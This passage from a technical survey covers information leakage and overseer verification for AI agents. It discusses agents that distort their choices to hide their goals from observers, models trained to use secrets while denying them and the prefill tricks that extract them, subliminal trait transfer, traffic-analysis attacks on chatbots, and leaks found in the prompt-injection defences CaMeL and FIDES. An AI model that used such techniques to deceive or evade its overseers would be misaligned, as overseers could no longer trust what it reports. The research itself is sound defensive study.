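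*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an adjustable defense against an observer who tests which goals could explain an agent's choices. The agent alters its choices so that its true goal passes the test by a smaller margin. At full strength, the true goal barely passes, but the altered choices serve that goal less well.

These results don't overturn the 2024 theorem, because the agents distort their behavior instead of merely making it more random. Kim and colleagues' simulated observers use standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that behavior reflects the agent's real goals. An observer who knew the agent's code could allow for the deception, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how much would stay hidden from that observer. The same deception could mislead an overseer who had good reason to ask what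 the agent was trying to do.

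## What real observers see that the definitions leave out

Every criterion so far, from noninterference to opacity, limits what an observer can infer from a particular view. A real observer may see more than that view includes, or see it more often.

The bargaining agent accepts an offer of 8 whatever its reserve price, so the content of its reply reveals nothing about that price and satisfies noninterference. But suppose the agent counts from 1 up to its reserve price, one number per second, before it compares the price with the offer. A buyer could then offer 8, time the reply, and learn all 3 bits of the price from the delay.

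### Where a program stops

A program can also leak information by never finishing. A loop may end for some secrets and run forever for others, and no tool can decide in every case whether a loop will end. Many tools therefore enforce a weaker requirement called termination-insensitive noninterference. In its traditional form, it requires two runs with the same public input to give the same public result if both finish. Its defenders argued that little could leak this way, because whether a program finishes is a yes-or-no fact, which reveals at most one bit per run.

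*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) showed that a program that prints as it runs can leak much more than one bit. Its example program counts up from 0 and prints each number on a public channel. Once it has printed the secret number, it enters an endless loop that does nothing, so the last number on the channel is the secret.

Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, leading tools at the time, all accept this program. The commands that count and print don't refer to the secret, and the endless loop prints nothing and changes no variable. Making the program crash works just as well as making it loop.

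Askarov and colleagues then worked out what such tools do guarantee. As in gradual release, let $K_i$ be the set of secrets consistent with the first $i$ outputs. Let $P_i$ be the set of secrets that are consistent with the first $i-1$ outputs and also lead the program to produce another output, whatever it is. The guarantee is that

$$K_i = P_i$$

whereas the strict version of noninterference requires $K_i = K_{i-1}$. The observer may learn something from the arrival of another output, but nothing more from its content. If the program is deterministic and the public input is fixed, the program can therefore print only one sequence, and the secret affects only how far it gets.

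This makes large secrets slow to leak. On a 3 GHz machine, the attack revealed a 32-bit integer in under six seconds. At that rate, a credit card number with about 50 unknown bits would take roughly 18 and a half days. Askarov and colleagues proved that no program with this guarantee can do fundamentally better. To reveal every possible $N$-bit secret with certainty in a single run, a program needs an observer who watches for at least $2^N - 1$ steps. If all secrets are equally likely, an observer who watches for $t$ steps can guess the secret with a probability of at most

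$$\frac{t+1}{2^N}$$

Each extra bit doubles the time required, so a random 128-bit encryption key is out of reach.

The theorem doesn't protect the reserve price, because a program can count through all eight possibilities almost at once. It also doesn't protect a long password that its owner picked from a list of a million common ones, since a program could count through the list. Programs with several processes can leak faster still, and Moore, Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security*, note that the leakage grows in proportion to the number of processes.

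Preventing these leaks entirely can rule out useful programs. Earlier type systems prevented them by banning every loop whose condition depends on a secret. This excludes a program that keeps subtracting 1 from a secret number until it is no longer positive, even though the program always finishes.

Moore and colleagues instead call a termination checker while the program runs. If the checker can determine from public information alone whether a loop will end, the program continues. Otherwise the system stops it. They also describe a version with a leakage budget that shrinks at every loop that might leak. The system stops the program when the budget runs out. When they applied a modified compiler to a large existing Jif program, they found by inspection that every loop it flagged was certain to finish. So code written in good faith may rarely leak this way, though one program is weak evidence.

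### Declaring that a program may stall

In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (2020), Bay and Askarov proposed treating leaks of this kind as a form of declassification. Their example is a news widget from an untrusted supplier that shows news on a user's favorite topic, which is secret. The widget fetches fresh news on every tenth use and may wait forever for the server to answer. A strict rule would reject the widget because of that wait. A rule that ignored stalling would accept it, but would also accept a malicious widget that revealed the topic by counting up to a number that stood for it and then stalling.

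In their system, the programmer puts the widget inside a marked block. Code in the block may stall for reasons that depend on secrets, while the strict rule applies everywhere else. When the block ends, the observer may learn only that it ended. Each block needs an "authority", which limits whose secrets the ending may reveal. The programmer can give untrusted code a restricted authority that covers only the fact of finishing, so the code can't use it to release the secrets themselves.

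Suppose the bargaining agent asks its principal before selling at exactly its reserve price, and the principal sometimes never answers. A buyer who gets no reply to an offer of 5 can infer that the reserve price is 5. Putting the consultation in a marked block would add the silence to the list of releases that a reviewer checks, but the buyer could still make the inference.

### How long a reply takes

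Whether a computation stops is an extreme case of when it stops. Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf point out in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* that a secret determining whether something happens also determines when, with "never" as one of the possible times.

Timing-sensitive noninterference adds the time of each output to what the observer sees. Most formal definitions measure time by counting the program's steps. Counting steps catches a program that does two idle steps if a secret bit is 1 and one if it is 0, and then publishes a constant. It misses a program that copies one of two variables depending on the bit. Both copies take one step, but one may be faster because its variable is already in the processor's fast memory. Kashyap and colleagues point out that many proofs use the step-counting definition, but preventing the published attacks requires the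 stronger definition based on real time. Bay and Askarov also extended their definition by counting steps, and they call this treatment of time "admittedly academic" given the many side channels in real hardware.

A system can meet a timing-sensitive definition by making every case as slow as the slowest. The counting agent would then always take eight seconds, instead of 4.5 seconds on average. This doesn't work for a loop with no upper limit, so systems that do this usually ban loops that depend on secrets, or ban public outputs after them.

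Another way is to split a program into parts for different clearance levels and run them on a schedule that no secret can affect. This allows any loop, but the machine may have to run several copies of the program. It also doesn't work for the bargaining agent, because the agent's public replies have to depend on its secret price. Other systems accept some leakage through timing and only limit its rate or total.

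### Encrypted conversations

Someone who taps the connection to a chatbot can't read the encrypted replies but can see when each packet of data arrives and how large it is. TLS, the usual encryption for internet traffic, adds only a fixed amount to a message's length. Chatbots often send a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the packet sizes reveal the length of each token. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarizes an early attack in which Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

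McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each of 28 models from major providers 100 versions of a question about it, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the encrypted packets and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

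They then projected the results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the chosen topic. In this projection, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models, and half of them for eight models. The attack was less effective against Amazon's Nova models and most of Google's Gemini models. The Gemini models sent many tokens together, which may have helped protect them.

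The claim of no false alarms is less certain than it sounds. An eavesdropper who finds a fifth of the target conversations raises one correct alarm for every 50,000 conversations, so a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 50,000 would make half the alarms wrong. The experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, which is too few to rule out a rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but they also note that real eavesdroppers could have advantages missing from the experiment, such as longer conversations and several conversations from the same user.

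They tried three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. The score in the table combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations the classifier finds, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Defense | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
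| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Adding fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some providers declined to act or never responded. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, explains that OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response. Microsoft copied this on Azure, and Mistral added something similar. Microsoft, assessing its own product, considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical.

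Random text adds noise, so it reduces leakage without removing it. To achieve noninterference for this view, a provider would have to send packets of the same size at a fixed rate for the same length of time, whatever the reply. Users would wait longer, and the provider would send a lot of useless data.

Later work has widened the list of things an eavesdropper can infer. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From packet sizes and times, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the prompt's category, out of six, with 76.7%. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. An eavesdropper might therefore discover that a secret negotiation is taking place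 without seeing any offers. However, Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper has a complete list of the possibilities and labeled examples of each, and real traffic would include tasks that aren't on the list.

Overseers could use the same leak to check on agents without reading private content, but how well this works depends on the method. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on encrypted traffic from agents that were doing either ordinary work or cyberattacks. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the attacks. All 13 were more than 90% accurate overall, but calling every case harmless would also have been 90% accurate, because 189 of the 209 test cases were harmless.

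### Running the same moment again

A cap on leakage per run doesn't limit total leakage if the observer can repeat the run. Christiano's controller stops an operator from editing a digital person's state, but not from saving a copy of it. The operator can then run the person from that copy on one input, discard the result, and start again from the same copy with another. *Secure homes for digital people* concedes that cryptography alone can't prevent this on ordinary computers, because each of these runs is a valid history.

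The two-offer limit described earlier kept the buyer's chance of guessing the price to at most 3/8. But a buyer with a snapshot of the agent could offer 4, restore the snapshot, and then offer 2 or 6 depending on the reply. Three runs, with one offer each, reveal the exact price. The buyer can then offer the real agent exactly that amount. The agent followed its rule in every run, but it can't count the earlier offers because it has no memory of them. Similarly, an attacker can defeat a password checker that locks after three wrong guesses by restoring it before it locks.

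In Christiano's example, an attacker exposes a person to a billion different inputs until one produces the desired response. The person may be careful in nearly every situation, but the attacker needs only one lapse. Replay therefore makes it much easier to find rare disclosures, which barely affect average leakage. If one input in a billion would make an agent reveal everything, an attacker who tries a billion inputs at random has about a 63% chance of finding one. An attacker who learns from each reply might need far fewer tries.

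Some guarantees still hold under replay. A deterministic system that satisfies noninterference reveals nothing about its secrets, even after a billion runs. The agent that trades only at 4 or 8 never reveals more than whether its price is at most 4.

Probabilistic noninterference may fail if the snapshot includes the agent's random numbers, because two runs that each satisfy the definition can together reveal the secret. Suppose an agent encrypts its price with a one-time pad and publishes the result. After the buyer restores the snapshot, the agent uses the same pad again. If the buyer can then get it to encrypt a message the buyer already knows, the buyer can work out the pad and then the price.

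### A single timeline

Christiano's remedy is to let a person's state move forward only once from each moment. The simplest version uses a small tamper-resistant device that contains a secret key and a counter. To move the person forward by one step,

1. the operator gives the next input to the device;
2. the device signs the input together with the counter's current value, and then adds 1 to the counter;
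3. the controller checks that the signature is valid and that the count matches the person's current step, and only then processes the input.

An operator who restores an old snapshot can't get a new input signed with the old count. They could reuse the original signed input, but that would only produce the original output. A person who wants to be copied can authorize another device. A trusted third party could do the signing without special hardware, but every new input would then need a round trip to that party.

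*Secure homes for digital people* also describes a version with simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. Each step requires a particular set of 100 devices. The controller turns the proposed input and the serial numbers of the next 100 devices into a string of 100 bits. Each bit specifies which secret the operator must extract from the corresponding device. A different input would give a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal both its secrets.

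A third version would replace the trusted hardware with a small quantum computer holding a secret that nobody can copy. Christiano put the chance that this could work at 85% or more, but said it needed new ideas and analysis. It would fail against an attacker with a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home. It would also do nothing about copies made before the person set up the protection, since an attacker could set it up separately for each copy.

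A single timeline lets an agent keep a reliable count of the offers it has answered, so a cap on the total number of offers would work as intended. One run would still reveal just as much.

### Models that deny having a secret

Nobody can calculate a language model's leakage exactly, so researchers give a model a known secret and see whether an auditor can find it. This test can show that the model leaks, but it can't rule out a leak, because another auditor might find a secret that the first one missed.

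In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had one. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in three sentences, without revealing it. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while claiming not to know the user's gender.

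Cywiński and colleagues used a smaller language model as the auditor to imitate a weak overseer checking a stronger system. They told it what kind of secret to look for, then allowed it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

When asked directly, the models mostly refused to answer. The most effective way around this was to begin the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. Another method was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. With these methods, which don't use the model's internals, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for both the hidden instruction and the user's gender. If the auditor starts with even odds on the gender, that is at least 0.84 bits of min-entropy leakage out of a possible 1.

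The secret word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language made these methods notably more successful.

Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information from inside the models. One technique, the logit lens, shows which words a model's intermediate calculations favour. Another uses sparse autoencoders to break those calculations into features that people can label. When the models faced direct questions about their secrets, these techniques helped with the instruction and the gender, but less than writing the start of the answer did. They hardly helped with the secret word. A likely reason is that a model can refuse to answer without processing its secret. The techniques did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret.

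Looking inside a model helped less than talking to it because of how well the particular tools worked. An auditor with the complete code and state could run a copy of the model and try every conversational trick on it too, so access to the internals is in principle at least as useful as conversation alone.

The experiment also shows that leakage depends on what an observer is allowed to do, as well as what the observer sees. To write the start of a model's answer, an observer must control text that normally only the model produces. In Christiano's design, the signed state could include the words a person has already spoken, which would prevent the operator from forging them.

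We can't tell from these results how well a model could keep a secret if it were more strongly disposed to. Each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets acquired in more complicated ways could be harder to find. They also acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have uncovered the secrets through a longer conversation, without any special technique.

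### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

An observer may also pick up information from a view without knowing it is there. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model could pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says that it loves cats.

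Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only a few animals.

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect in open models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A setting called the rank determines how much the addition can learn. They found the effect was usually strongest at a middle rank. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

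The figure also depended on the student's instructions. At rank 32, it fell from 50% to 13% when the researchers removed the model's standard introductory text before asking the questions. With a different introduction, which told the model that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 98% at rank 8. It fell to 1% when the researchers restored the standard introduction for the questions.

This is good evidence that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait, but it doesn't show that the numbers contain no information about the teacher. The teacher generated the numbers before anyone chose the student's training method, so that choice can't change what they contain. If a student trained with LoRA acquires the teacher's preference from them, the numbers depended on that preference and the teacher violated noninterference. A student that learns nothing from the same numbers is a less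 effective observer. Checking that an output looks unrelated to a secret, as the filter in these experiments did, is therefore a weak test of whether it leaks.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how much information gets through. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 examples, and picking out one animal from 32 takes only 5 bits. A general preference that affects everything a model writes may also be easier to pass on than a single fact, such as a reserve price.

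The dispute over the cause isn't fully settled either. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether LoRA also explains the strong, consistent results that Cloud and colleagues got there.

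## What an overseer can verify without reading the secret

An overseer may want to confirm that an agent keeps its secret without learning the secret. Watching the agent work can't confirm this. Suppose the bargaining agent accepts an offer of 4. It may have compared the offer with its reserve price of 3, or it may accept every offer of 4 or more and ignore its reserve price. Only the first method leaks information about the price, but in this run the overseer sees the same acceptance either way.

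### Requirements on whole sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the difficulty by treating a system as the set of all its possible runs. An inspector can check many security rules one run at a time. For example, a program might be forbidden to write to the network after reading a file. A single log in which it does so proves a violation, and the program complies if every run follows the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a trace property.

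Noninterference is a requirement on the whole set of runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in others. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty, as opposed to a trace property, which each run meets or fails on its own. Service contracts contain both kinds. A one-second limit on the average response time in each run is a trace property. The same limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty, since a few slow runs may be acceptable if the rest are fast.

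In a deterministic system, a violation of noninterference consists of two runs with the same public input, different secrets and different views, so one run alone cannot prove a violation. For example, the bargaining agent accepts an offer of 4 when its price is 3 and refuses the same offer when its price is 6.

Two runs show that an agent breaks a declassification policy only if their secrets also agree on every escape hatch. Showing that it breaks a leakage cap can take more than two runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) applies Smith's formula for deterministic programs with equally likely secrets. Under that formula, a program breaks a min-entropy cap of $n$ bits when one public input can produce at least $2^n + 1$ different views. An overseer needs three different views to show that a 1-bit cap is broken, and 1,025 for a 10-bit cap.

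Opacity is harder to refute from outside. Even if a run seems to give the secret away, another run that the overseer hasn't seen may produce the same outputs with a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider prove that, for the same reason, no finite set of runs can refute generalized noninterference or similar policies that require some other run to be possible.

### What tests can show

An overseer who can set the secret can search directly for a violation of noninterference. The owner hands over a copy of the agent without its real price. The overseer sets the price to 3 and offers 4, then sets the price to 6 and makes the same offer. If the agent is deterministic, different replies prove a leak.

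If the overseer can't set the secret, different replies to the same offer are ambiguous. The owner may have changed the price between runs, or the agent may reply at random.

Passing such tests proves much less than failing them. With eight prices and eight offers, 64 tests cover every combination of one price and one offer. An agent could pass them all by accepting only offers of 8 at first, then start using its price at the hundredth offer of a run. Clarkson and Schneider consider an observer who can restart a system any number of times. At any moment this observer has seen only a finite number of unfinished runs, and an insecure system could have produced the same runs.

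Testing is even weaker when an agent's output is partly random. If the agent prints its secret price in one run in a million, a thousand tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

### Two copies of one program

An overseer who has the code can try to prove that it satisfies noninterference. One method is self-composition, the subject of *Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011). It turns a question about two runs of a program into a question about one run of a longer program. The overseer

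1. copies the program and renames every variable in the copy, so that `price` becomes `price'`;
2. joins the two programs, so that the copy runs after the original;
3. assumes that both start with the same public inputs, and assumes nothing about their secrets;
4. proves that their public outputs match once both have finished.

Take a seller with three lines of code:

```
x := offer + price
y := x - price
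accept := (y >= 8)
```

A cautious checker that treats anything computed from the price as secret would reject this program. Self-composition adds three more lines that repeat the computation with `offer'` and `price'`. The price cancels out in both the original and the copy, so `y` equals `offer` and `y'` equals `offer'`. The two offers are equal by assumption, so `accept` and `accept'` must match.

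The proof never uses a particular price. It covers every possible price at once, and the overseer doesn't have to read the real one.

If the last line were `accept := (y >= price)`, the proof would fail. With an offer of 4, a `price` of 3 and a `price'` of 6, the original accepts and its copy refuses. A failed proof can therefore lead the overseer to the pair of runs a tester would have looked for.

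The overseer can adapt the method to declassification by adding an assumption. For the agent that trades only at 4 or 8, the assumption is that `price` and `price'` are either both at most 4 or both above 4. Both copies then trade at the same price, so their replies match.

Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version. If $k$ runs are always enough to show a violation, then joining $k$ copies of the system reduces the hyperproperty to a trace property, which overseers can verify by established methods. Checking a leakage cap of 1 bit takes three copies, but a cap of 10 bits takes 1,025, so the method is practical only for small caps.

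The four-step version compares outputs only if both copies finish, so it misses leaks that depend on whether a program stalls. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends self-composition to requirements that another run of a certain kind exists, including generalized noninterference. Engineers can check these requirements with the tools for TLA+, a language that industry has long used to verify designs of complex systems. However, Lamport and Schneider say these tools are most useful for high-level designs, and a secure design can still lead to an insecure program.

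### How a secure design becomes an insecure program

Clarkson and Schneider describe a system design that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with nothing specifying which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit correctly implements this design, but anyone who sees its output learns the secret.

Narrowing a design's options in this way is called refinement. It can't break a trace property, because if every run complies, the runs that remain do too. But it can break a hyperproperty that depends on the runs it removes.

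The same thing could happen to the bargaining agent. Its design might specify only that the agent may accept or refuse any offer. The design would then look secure, because every reply would be possible at every price. But the ordinary agent, which consults its price, also fits this design.

An overseer can avoid the problem by choosing a requirement that a finite set of runs can refute. One example is observational determinism, which requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same to the observer, regardless of the secret or of any choice the system makes internally. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates this requirement.

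The strictness that makes observational determinism safe would also make it reject the seller that decides every offer by tossing a coin, even though the seller's replies reveal nothing about its price.

### What automatic checking costs

Finding proofs by hand is slow. A model checker is a program that searches a finite model of a system for violations. Clarkson and colleagues designed HyperLTL, a logic for stating hyperproperties in a form that a model checker can use. Observational determinism becomes

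$$\forall \pi\; \forall \pi'.\;\; \pi[0] =_{\text{in}} \pi'[0] \;\rightarrow\; \pi =_{\text{out}} \pi'$$

Any two runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that start with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs at every step.

How much memory and time a check needs depends on the requirement. Observational determinism, a fixed declassification policy or a fixed leakage cap can be checked with memory logarithmic in the number of states, and in polynomial time. Generalized noninterference is harder to check because it requires that for any two runs there is a third. Checking it takes memory polynomial in the number of states, and the known methods can take exponential time. HyperLTL can also express requirements that switch between "all runs" and "some run" many times, and each further switch can add another exponential to the resources needed.

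Even the easiest case takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory. A single 32-bit variable has more than four billion possible values. Clarkson and colleagues' 2014 prototype checked models of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less but couldn't scale to 1,000. The bargaining agent already has 64 combinations of price and offer. Clarkson and colleagues built the prototype to show that such checking was possible, and they expected methods that handle many states together to scale much better.

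### Running the public part on a dummy secret

Instead of proving that a program satisfies noninterference, an overseer can ask the owner to run it in a way that guarantees it. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, propose running the program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the system works as follows:

- The public run receives the real public inputs and a dummy value in place of each secret. It produces all the public outputs.
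- The secret run receives all the real inputs. It produces the secret outputs, and the system discards any public output it tries to send.

The guarantee holds for any program, even a malicious one. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that the public run never receives the real secret, so its outputs can't depend on that secret. The overseer therefore has to verify the software that manages the two runs, but not the program inside. Devriese and Piessens prove, for a simple model language, that their method also prevents leaks through stalling and timing, as long as the public run never waits for the secret one.

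If a program already satisfied noninterference, including the condition on stalling, its outputs stay the same whenever it would normally finish. Devriese and Piessens measured running time and memory use with seven standard JavaScript benchmarks on a two-core computer. Running the two copies one after the other took at least about twice as long as normal. Running them in parallel took 2% to 25% longer but used 50% to 100% more memory. An eighth program, which spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs, ran faster than normal because the two copies could wait at the same time.

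A program that leaks will behave differently under Devriese and Piessens's method. They give the example of a script in a webmail page that sends the text of the user's email to another website. With their method, the website instead receives a request based on a dummy value, which is what the user would want.

Using a dummy price works less well for the bargaining agent, because its replies have to depend on its real price. With a dummy price of 4, it accepts an offer of 4 even if its real price is 6, and the owner sells at a loss.

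Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the method to allow declassification. If the dummy price depended only on whether the real price is at most 4, the ordinary agent's code could behave like the agent that trades only at 4 or 8.

Devriese and Piessens also suggest warning the user when the two runs disagree about a public output, since disagreement is a sign that the original program leaks. Only the owner of the secret should receive this warning. If the dummy price is 8 and a buyer offers 4, the runs disagree only when the real price is at most 4, so an overseer who saw the warning would learn this about the price.

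### Whether the verified code is the code that runs

An owner could show the overseer a secure program and then run a different one. To rule this out, the overseer needs evidence that the program they examined produced the replies.

Hardware can provide some of this evidence through remote attestation, in which a computer signs a statement about the software it is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to let a developer prove that a public guardrail, such as a content filter, checked a private agent's reply. In their system,

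1. the developer loads a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, into an isolated environment that the hardware protects;
2. the platform records a hash of the wrapper;
3. the developer loads the private agent as a secret input, which the hash doesn't cover;
4. the platform signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the request and the reply;
5. the user computes the expected hashes and checks the signature.

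This is close to what an overseer needs. The agent stays private, but anyone can inspect the code between it and the outside world. In principle, that code could be a wrapper that gives the public run a dummy secret.

Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's cloud service. It detected all their simulated attacks, which altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without the protection. Each signed statement added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The computer cost 19 cents an hour to rent, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

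The overseer still has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that attestation shows what software the system launched with, and that its strength also depends on an up-to-date record of the approved version. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the language model ran on an outside service, so the evidence could show which service the wrapper called but not which model weights produced the answer.

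Attestation also doesn't show that the attested program is the only one with the secret. The owner could give the reserve price to a second program that emails it to the buyer.

Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The provider publishes a commitment to a model, which fixes the model without revealing it, and later proves that a particular reply came from that model. Such proofs have been slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to verify the proof. The paper's own protocol verifies in about 12 milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights and internal values, which may be part of the secret state.

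*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation, after the model has replied at its normal speed. Proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters still took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. An ordinary processor can check a proof of the same size in about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet proved that the tested version hides everything it is meant to hide.

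Song's system is meant to catch providers who save money by substituting a cheaper model, so it tolerates small deviations. At the default setting, a reply can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the model's sampling rule. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Even this would be too lenient for the bargaining agent's overseer, because a single altered token is enough to state a price from 1 to 8.

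## Applying the criteria to language-model agents

Suppose a language model does the bargaining, and its input contains both the instructions that state its reserve price and the buyer's messages. The model processes all of this text together, and any word of it may affect any word of the reply. Nobody knows how to tell from the model's parameters which words affected the reply.

This is a problem for information-flow control, the usual way to enforce rules like noninterference in working software. It labels each piece of data by sensitivity or origin, carries the labels through the computation and blocks forbidden flows. In ordinary code the labels can be precise. If a program adds a secret number to a public one, the sum becomes secret and the other variables keep their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that with a language model, we can currently only assume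 that the output has every label of the input. A seller that had read its reserve price could then not send the buyer even a greeting. Because agents feed their outputs back in as inputs, the labels spread until nearly everything is secret.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how much strict labels reduce an agent's usefulness. Their agent writes a complete plan before it reads any outside data, and a checker then follows the labels through the plan. With the label checks on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which attackers try to hijack the agent. However, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker mostly rejected plans that used outside data in a sensitive action, which many legitimate tasks require.

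The attacks in AgentDojo are prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page or email that the agent should treat only as data. Most research on labels for agents aims to prevent these attacks by enforcing a form of noninterference in which untrusted text takes the place of the secret and the agent's sensitive actions take the place of the view. The same methods can protect secrets, but results from a benchmark of hijacked payments are only indirect evidence of how well an agent would hide its reserve price.

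### Labels in the software around the model

One response is to accept that nobody can track labels through the model, and to enforce the guarantee in the software that calls it. FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) and CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) both take this approach.

FIDES keeps one label for everything the model has read, with one part for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. Before each tool call, it checks this label and the labels of the call's arguments against the tool's policy. To stop the label from becoming too strict too soon, FIDES can hide a tool's result from the main model and have a quarantined model examine it.

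In CaMeL, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values, but can't call tools. As Girrens and Wang describe it, each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy on which values it accepts. These policies can be more precise than a ranking from public to secret, but the guarantee depends on someone writing each one correctly.

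*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that neither system gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop, and its secrecy guarantee ignores what an observer can infer from which branch a program took. A seller that compares an offer with its price and then sends a fixed word leaks in this way. FIDES also has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information, but its designers left it off in their own tests. The exception would suit the seller badly, because the entire secret has only eight possible values.

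CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks in it. One concerns branches that a program doesn't take. Their example reveals whether a bank balance is above some threshold, and a version for the seller would look like this:

```
above = True
tmp = True
if price > 4: tmp = False
if tmp: above = False
if above: send_email(buyer)
```

If the price is 6, the third line changes `tmp` to False, and CaMeL labels `tmp` secret because the change depended on the price. The fourth line then does nothing, so `above` stays True and keeps its public label. The last line seems to depend only on public data, so CaMeL allows the email. If the price is 3, `above` becomes False and the buyer gets no email. Either way, the buyer learns whether the price is above 4. Fenton described this pattern in 1974.

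The other leak comes from the ordinary Python loop that tries again when a policy blocks a program. Like a stall, a blocked attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. CaMeL does not track labels in this loop, so an attacker can use it to ask a different yes-or-no question on each attempt. Three attempts would be enough to learn the reserve price.

### A theorem for agents that write their own code

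Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language, LLMbda, that labels every value and every conversation with the model. A conversation's label covers everything the program has sent in it. A program can copy a conversation, use the copy to ask about secret data and then discard it, which leaves the original's label unchanged. It can also clear a conversation and start again. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the conversation's label. A programmer can therefore write CaMeL's division between two models in LLMbda, rather than adopt it as a fixed design.

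LLMbda prevents the untaken-branch leak by stopping any run that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. The stop can reveal one bit of information, but a program can't catch it and continue, so it can't leak more bits this way in the same run.

Their main theorem is a version of probabilistic noninterference that tolerates this kind of stopping. Let $\mu_s(v)$ be the probability that a program finishes with the visible result $v$ when the secret is $s$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may stall or the language may stop it. The proof shows that a single function $\omega$ limits them for every secret:

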